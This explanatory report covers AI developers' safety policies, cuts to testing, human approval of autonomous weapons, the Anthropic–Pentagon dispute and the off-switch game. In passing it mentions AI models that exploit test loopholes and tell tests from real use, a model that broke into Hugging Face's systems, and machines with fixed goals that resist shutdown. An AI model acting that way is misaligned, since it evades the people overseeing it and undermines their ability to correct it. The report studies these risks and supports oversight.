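Anthropic promised that if its security was not ready, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability. It wrote in its policy, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

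Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, but only for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

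| If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready and... | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | Pause training | Delay until there is a strong case that Anthropic has contained catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone |
| every rival at the frontier has strong safeguards | Pause training | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds them |
| some rival at the frontier lacks them | Pause training, or lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |

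The last row is the hard case because a close rival also tempts the leader to cut corners in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The promise in the second row resembles the promise to match a rival's restraint that could end a race between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the second-row promise requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single careless or secretive developer is enough to cancel it.

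Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This was never in doubt, and a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on that freedom.

The new policy requires more disclosure but puts no firm limit on the risks Anthropic can take. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the danger that other companies' models already pose, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission.

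Anthropic's main reason was a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. In Gan's model, the world becomes safer when one lab nearly halts, but all the labs in that model are equally careful. Anthropic's argument holds only if the developer that pauses is safer than those that continue, and if its research and influence would outweigh the danger it would add by continuing. The policy does not estimate either effect.

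### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. The first version of the framework was stricter about releases because it ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025).

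The 2025 version also covers what happens if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened,
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- announces the change publicly,
- and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

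OpenAI's framework justifies lowering safeguards after a rival's reckless release on the grounds that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Fortune reported criticism of this clause. If every developer adopted the clause and kept to it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But a developer without such a rule could still begin lowering its safeguards, and the others could follow, each keeping its own slightly stronger than that developer's.

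The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second, but a second model that might escape human control adds a new danger. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 4%, regardless of which came first.

OpenAI's promise about Critical capability had its first real test in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards and paused some training in August, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter rules. OpenAI did not use a rival's behaviour as a reason to relax its safeguards.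 Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The same post gives a rare figure for the computing power that oversight needs, roughly 20% of what the monitored model use takes, although this varies a lot between workloads. That is twice the tax that Leike feared customers might not accept. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because much of OpenAI's monitoring covers training and internal tests, where customers are not comparing prices. Still, OpenAI accepted this overhead despite close competition, after it had seen an actual breach.

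OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework because its models are approaching or reaching thresholds it mostly wrote in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic likewise chose to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher levels. A company learns most about its thresholds when a model gets close to them, but that is also when keeping the original promise starts to require sacrifices.

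### How far the retreat has gone

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, assessed nine companies for its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents, reporting and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Meta was fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts".

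The grades warrant some caution. The institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. The three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) and leave customers to add the controls they need.

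The finding about pause commitments is easier to check. Anthropic's documents plainly support it, while OpenAI's are more mixed because its 2025 framework still contains an instruction to halt. METR's list of policies with conditions for halting development, compiled seven months before the index, includes all four companies, but a policy can qualify for the list even if its condition has an escape clause.

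The number of safety policies has been growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Such a law makes promises harder to break, but it can also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both address the legal requirements in separate documents and keep their more ambitious policies voluntary. OpenAI's legal document, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), covers only the parts of its Preparedness Framework that are relevant to those requirements.

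### Less time for testing

A company can also leave its written policy unchanged but spend less time on the tests behind it. The Decoder mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation let it strike a good balance. No published figures appear to track testing time across models, so it is hard to know how large the reduction was or whether other companies made similar cuts.

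OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated tests that can "keep up with this faster cadence". It also says that OpenAI uses slower expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things. An automated test that takes a day could find as many dangerous abilities as a month of manual work, but somebody would have to compare the two methods to know whether it does.

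Anthropic (2026) notes that extensive laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It supported one such trial to find out how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology was, and the results remained ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Tests can therefore miss more problems even if companies spend as long on them as before.

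Looser testing rules can sometimes lead to better tests. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and in 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Its teams had been rushing, and had finished one round three days late to do it better. The longer interval meant fewer tests but gave staff time to improve their methods.

### Did rivalry cause the changes?

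Anthropic has openly blamed competition for the change to its safety commitments. Firstpost reports a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor cites an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements are evidence, but Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, since blaming rivals sounds better than blaming profits. No particular rival's conduct triggered the change. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen", so if competition was the cause, the expectation of it was enough.

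Unworkable thresholds are a serious alternative explanation for the revision, and Anthropic had complained about them beforehand. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Under the old policy, uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold could be enough to trigger the next level of safeguards. The company feared that it could not achieve some of these safeguards alone. Its announcement cites the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

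Unclear tests explain why Anthropic wanted different thresholds, but not why it dropped the pause. A company without rivals could wait for a better test, but waiting is much riskier when a competitor may take the lead in the meantime.

Better knowledge of the risk plausibly explains some earlier changes. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, because it had concluded that early forms of this ability did not require such strong safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into use, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Both arguments may be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or is weakening a standard it will soon have to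 meet. The 2026 revision differs because Anthropic did not claim that the danger was smaller than it had thought, and its recommendations for the industry remain demanding.

Rivalry is hard to separate from ordinary commercial interest, since a monopolist would also lose income during a pause. In Gan's model, rivalry accounts for most of what a lab loses by delay, but this is largely due to the assumption that labs race hard. There is little evidence about particular companies. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) linked this to preparations for a stock market listing. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team.

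The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that explaining Anthropic's revision by competitive pressure "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong". That seems about right, because ambiguous thresholds and unattainable safeguards brought Anthropic closer to a pause, and competition made pausing look unacceptable. OpenAI's clause shows that the company was worried about rivals, but there is little sign that it has relaxed anything because of them.

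### Can a reputation for caution pay?

If customers and employees reward careful developers, a safety promise may offset some of the burden it places on a company. Anthropic, for example, advertises its caution and also competes at the frontier. It says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The requirement also pushed its researchers to build more accurate filters for dangerous content, which helped make the promise easier to keep. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first.

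Anthropic has also won large customers, including the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which is making Claude available to its more than 276,000 employees. But Claude's abilities and price could explain KPMG's decision just as well as the model's safety could. A better test of whether safety attracts customers would compare sales of similar products with different safety records, or follow a company's sales after it weakened a safety promise.

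Customers also want different protections from the ones that frontier safety policies mainly provide. A business that buys a coding agent benefits directly from a check that stops the agent from deleting company files, but it gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a weapon, because that harm would fall mainly on others. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic was to choose, among adequate temporary safeguards, whichever changed the customer's experience least. Demand for reliable products may therefore create little demand for protection against catastrophe.

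Some employees care about the wider risks. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying publicly that it had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Losing a head of safety hurts a company, but one well-known departure is little evidence of how most engineers choose an employer.

A company's reputation for safety also depends on how it compares with its rivals. Anthropic still ranked first in the July 2026 index, with a C+, five months after it dropped its commitment to pause. Customers or recruits who wanted the most careful developer would have had no reason to leave. They reward a company for being safer than its rivals. This can raise standards when one company improves, but it does little to stop all of them from loosening their promises together.

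## Human approval of lethal force

War is the hardest case for keeping a human in the loop, because an army that waits for approval may lose a ship or a battle rather than customers, and its enemy will try to make approval slower or impossible. Armies are under pressure to do without approval because some attacks arrive faster than people can react, jamming cuts the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and cheap drones outnumber the people who can fly them.

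### Attacks that leave only seconds

Speed matters most in defence. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would reach the ship in about 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second in about 31. An approval that takes ten seconds uses about a tenth of the time available against the slower missile and a third against the faster one. If eight of the faster missiles arrive together and someone takes five seconds to approve each shot, the missiles hit before that person has approved the last shots.

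Navies dealt with the speed of incoming missiles long ago by making the human decision earlier. A crew can set an automatic gun such as the American Phalanx to fire by itself and can switch it off, so they are on the loop, supervising the gun rather than approving each shot. This is tolerable partly because almost anything that flies fast and low at a warship is a weapon. Many other military decisions allow more time. An officer planning an air strike on a building can usually get the plan reviewed first, so the case for automatic missile defence does not apply there.

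### When jamming cuts the link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small flying bomb that a pilot steers by live video. The video often cuts out in the last few hundred metres, either because of jamming or because the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks the target visually and steers the drone into it.

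In a March 2025 report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Ukrainian units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her report draws on interviews, not a controlled trial. In October 2024, Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters that most units hit their targets with 30–50% of their FPV drones, and that new pilots did so with as few as 10%. He predicted that the hit rate would be about 80% with AI guidance.

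One of the few baseline hit rates based on an actual count comes from Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine and wrote about it for War on the Rocks in 2025. In his unit, 43% of flights hit the intended target, or 20–30% if he included missions the unit had to decline. Some of the failures came from bad weather and technical faults, which terminal guidance does not fix. Guidance might improve the hit rate by less than twofold or by as much as eightfold, depending on which baseline is right.

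Even the smaller gain in hit rate is probably worth paying for. Jajcay put the price of a drone at about $500. If we assume guidance adds $100, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the cost of a hit from about $3,300 to $800. Raising it from 43% to 80% cuts the cost from about $1,160 to $750.

Neither saving comes from removing human approval, because a person still chose the target. The pilot instead gives up the chance to change their mind. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and during that time nobody can call it off if a civilian walks into view or the software starts following the wrong object.

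Another solution keeps the pilot in control throughout the flight. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight and cost, limits the range and can snag or break. But it shows that engineers can sometimes counter jamming by protecting the pilot's link to the drone instead of removing the need for it.

Automatic target selection leaves much more to software than terminal guidance does. A drone could fly into a jammed area with no target marked and attack whatever its software identifies as a tank. Requiring human approval would mean giving up the extra hits such a drone achieved over one that only steers itself to a target a person has picked. No published figures appear to compare the two.

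### More drones than pilots

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or roughly 12,300 a day. If each flight takes a pilot 20 minutes, flying that many takes about 4,100 pilot-hours a day. If the drones fly themselves and reconnaissance has already found the targets, people who spend 30 seconds choosing or confirming each one need only about 100 hours a day in total. Most of the labour is in the flying, which an army can automate while still requiring a person to approve each target.

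The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had begun using, on a small scale, software from the company Swarmer that lets several drones coordinate an attack among themselves after people have approved it. A typical operation with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers needed three people instead of nine.

The weak point is the quality of the approvals. Someone confirming 120 targets an hour, from pictures the software selected, may stop checking each one carefully. Adding reviewers would help, and at 30 seconds per target they would still cost far less than pilots.

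### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires American weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a human in the loop, and senior officials may approve weapons that choose their own targets.

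Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons differ mainly in who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. It may track them, time its shot and home in by itself. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it, even if a person is watching and can override it. A type of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone set to attack any T-72 it finds is autonomous.

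| What the software does | What the person does | Radio link needed | Status under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the drone stable | Chooses the target and steers to impact | Until impact | Manually guided munition, outside the directive |
| Steers to a chosen target | Chooses the target | Until the person has marked the target | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Chooses targets under supervision | Watches and can intervene | As long as the person must be able to intervene | Autonomous, senior review unless exempt |
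| Chooses targets alone | Sets the area, time and kind of target | None after launch | Autonomous, senior review |

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that operators can switch functions off and that the military has tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request input from an operator.

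Supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles, do not need senior review. The Pentagon has therefore already stopped requiring a person to approve each shot where seconds matter most, though it still keeps a person who can intervene.

The directive never defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clearing up such ambiguities when it revised the 2012 version. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which are most likely in a war. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the rules do not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the directive is internal policy, not a statute. The department can therefore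 rewrite it without Congress.

Congress may limit that freedom. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need a way for people to intervene or stop them, fail-safe manual control, and records of how they selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The law would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds. Without that office's tests, nobody would have good figures on how often the weapons pick the wrong target.

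### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over human approval of weapons in 2026 was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a timeline. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, including in July 2025, when the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

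That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Rosen quotes the same strategy memorandum as saying that the department must accept "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is the greater risk. She links this reasoning to the aim of outpacing China.

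Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the government may buy scattered data without a warrant, that AI can assemble this data into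 a picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

The Pentagon's case was mainly about who decides. Common Dreams reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that on 4 December 2025 the company had proposed that the military call it in real time for permission to override a restriction. An exception would then have needed approval from the company as well as from an officer, and waiting for a telephone call could take far longer than a commander's own decision.

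On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal letters, dated 3 March, on 4 March. One relied on section 3252 of the defence procurement code and the other on section 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

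### OpenAI's agreement

Late on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use for "all lawful purposes" but names three red lines, including mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. On 2 March the company added wording that explicitly bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses data the government has bought.

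The clause on weapons is weaker than the red line. It forbids the military to let the AI direct autonomous weapons by itself, but only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets, so this wording alone would probably not rule out an approved weapon.

OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls, and its security-cleared staff help to oversee their use. A drone that has lost its link could not use a cloud model, but such a model could in theory still choose targets for drones with a working link. Preventing this would depend on the filters, the staff and the contract. OpenAI says it is confident that these safeguards together prevent such use.

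These technical limits do have an advantage over Anthropic's terms. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Complying with a contractual ban does not slow the military, but the supplier may never learn of a breach.

### The courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because a different court had jurisdiction over each designation. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders to stop using Claude. The government appealed, and the case reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.

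On 27 August, District Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a law aimed at sabotage. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

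Supporters of the Pentagon thought this missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a supplier creates uncertainty about operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

The D.C. Circuit came closer to that view on 25 September, when it upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company could not access a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate subversion, not open enforcement of contract terms, and warned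 that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the section 4713 designation stands, even though Lin has struck down the other designation.

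Refusing was expensive for Anthropic. The company told Lin that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they returned in full. It also gained some goodwill. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. But Hegseth could turn to other vendors, so the refusal did not decide whether the military would have AI on its own terms.

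### Does human approval lose battles?

The court record contains no evidence that Anthropic's limits had hurt the Pentagon's operations on the battlefield. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the limits had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Outside the negotiations, Anthropic heard only praise for Claude's performance from its government customers. The Pentagon was worried about what a supplier might prevent it from doing in the future.

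The claim is more plausible for drones in a jammed area, but the number of hits lost by requiring human approval depends on how many targets a person can mark in time. Suppose an army launches 100 drones with terminal guidance, pilots mark targets for 80 of them before losing the link, and 75% of those hit, for a total of 60 hits. If the other 20 could choose their own targets with equal success, they would add 15 more. The army then loses a fifth of its possible hits by requiring human approval, which is serious but much less than it would lose by having no guidance at all.

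Machine errors reduce what the army loses by requiring human approval. If it considers a strike on its own troops or on civilians ten times as bad as a hit on the right target is good, the 20 extra drones are worth launching only if fewer than about 9% of their hits are on the wrong target.

The Patriot air defence system exceeded that rate in Iraq in 2003, when two of the eleven targets it fired at, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Patriots shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both of its crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The other nine targets were Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

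This was much more likely because real targets were so rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile. Even a system that wrongly attacked one friendly flight in 10,000 would have attacked about four. The board found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. The board recommended giving the operators more control.

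However, the Patriot incidents do not show that a human in the loop prevents such errors. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Tornado's crew died after Patriot operators accepted the computer's false identification and fired. In the F/A-18 case, an officer readied the launchers without realising that the system would then fire automatically. The operators in the Tornado case could have refused, but they had only seconds to decide and little information apart from the computer's mistake, and approval under those conditions adds delay and catches few errors.

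These incidents are also old, and the Patriot's software followed fixed rules. Modern image recognition may do better or worse, depending on smoke, camouflage and decoys. The enemy will look for ways to fool the software, so a low error rate in peacetime tests may not hold in combat.

Armies have a strong reason to prevent friendly fire because they bear the loss. They may give less weight to harm to enemy civilians, so a commander under pressure could drop a check that protects only civilians. The same externality can lead a company to drop a worthwhile check.

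Anthropic's argument about unreliability applies only to frontier models like Claude, not to the small image trackers that steer Ukrainian drones. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. Neither he nor the Pentagon published error rates for Claude in choosing targets. The argument could also stop applying if the models become reliable enough, as Amodei accepted in principle.

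Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). They meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but if the Pentagon cannot tell how a model will behave, it has just as much reason not to trust the model to choose whom to kill.

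The military is nevertheless moving towards more autonomy. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and a memo two months later set deadlines for creating it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Why nuclear weapons were easier

Rivals have agreed to keep humans in control of at least one military decision. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check that either side complies.

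Both countries could accept it because waiting for a human decision puts them at little disadvantage in nuclear war. Each has nuclear missiles on submarines, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so it can still retaliate after its leaders have taken time to think. A drone pilot who hesitates for a minute may lose the target, but a country can still strike an enemy city the next day. Nuclear decisions are also extremely rare, so there are enough people to make them.

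Launching missiles in response to a false alarm could kill millions of people. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few, and he was right. In the formula for a single check, the loss from a harmful action is so large here that human review is worth having even if errors are very rare.

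The United States had already committed to a human decision in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the Lima statement required no visible sacrifice. The statement also leaves open the steps before the decision, such as using AI to detect an attack or suggest targets. The Senate committee's draft has the same gap. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but Arms Control Today notes that the draft omits a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. If either country came to fear that a first strike could destroy its forces, it would have only minutes to launch them, and human control would require a much greater sacrifice.

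## Machines that accept being switched off and machines that only advise

An approval step or an off switch usually restricts a system that might perform better without it, so researchers have looked for designs that avoid this conflict. One is a machine that is uncertain about what people want and therefore does its job better by leaving its off switch alone. Another is a system that only answers questions or makes predictions and leaves all action to people. Both designs are conservative, but it is not obvious that either must perform worse than a system that acts without these limits.

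### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three co-authors looked for a machine without this incentive. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's aim is to maximise value for that person, but it has only probabilities for what U is. It can do one of three things:

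- act at once and bypass the person, which yields U,
- switch itself off, which yields 0,
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

A faultless person allows the action exactly when U is above zero, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the average over the robot's probabilities,

**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)**

The left side is the robot's expected value from deferring. The right side is its expected value from deciding alone, since it would then act if E[U] were positive and stop otherwise. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average is never smaller than E[U] or 0. Deferring to a person who makes no mistakes therefore never lowers the robot's expected value, and it strictly raises it if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even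 if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

Suppose U is +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and deferring to a person who never makes mistakes yields 6. Now suppose the person misjudges the action with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. Deferring is better when e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10e, so e must be below 5% for deferring to be better.

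Waiting also takes time. The last column of this table subtracts 0.3 for the delay.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting yields | Deferring yields | Highest error rate at which deferring pays | The same, with a delay cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% | 37% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% | 17% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% | 2% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% | Never pays |

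When asking causes no delay, the robot defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it does. As the robot improves, it gains less by asking, but the delay does as much harm as before. The net gain from checking a single action also shrinks in this way as an agent becomes safer. Higher stakes make deferring more worthwhile. If a bad action causes a loss of 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure should still defer to a person who errs up to about 9% of the time, ignoring delay.

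The theorem proves that accepting an off switch need not lower performance. Deferring is the best-performing choice for a machine that has the right aim and sound probabilities and works with a reliable person. But the theorem does not show how to build such a machine. It also covers only a single decision, and U includes only what matters to the person at the switch. If an action would harm strangers and the person does not care about them, letting it go ahead is a faultless decision by the game's standard.

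A designer might try to make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In an invented example, a robot can propose one of ten actions, of which one is worth +10 and the other nine are worth −10. If it picks the right action 95% of the time, deferring to a faultless person yields 9.5, only 0.5 more than acting on its own. If its designer makes it ignore what it knows, it picks the right action 10% of the time. Deferring then yields 1, which is 1 more than its best alternative, switching itself off. The robot's incentive to defer has doubled, but it has lost nearly 90% of its usefulness. With two actions to choose from, its usefulness would have fallen only to 5.

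### When the person errs

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also model an adult who errs mainly when little is at stake. If that person approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/5)), where e here is the mathematical constant, they wrongly reject an action worth 1 about 45% of the time but one worth 10 only 12% of the time.

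If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from deferring is

**σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)**

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random. The other term is what it gains because the person stops bad actions more often than good ones, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty about U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

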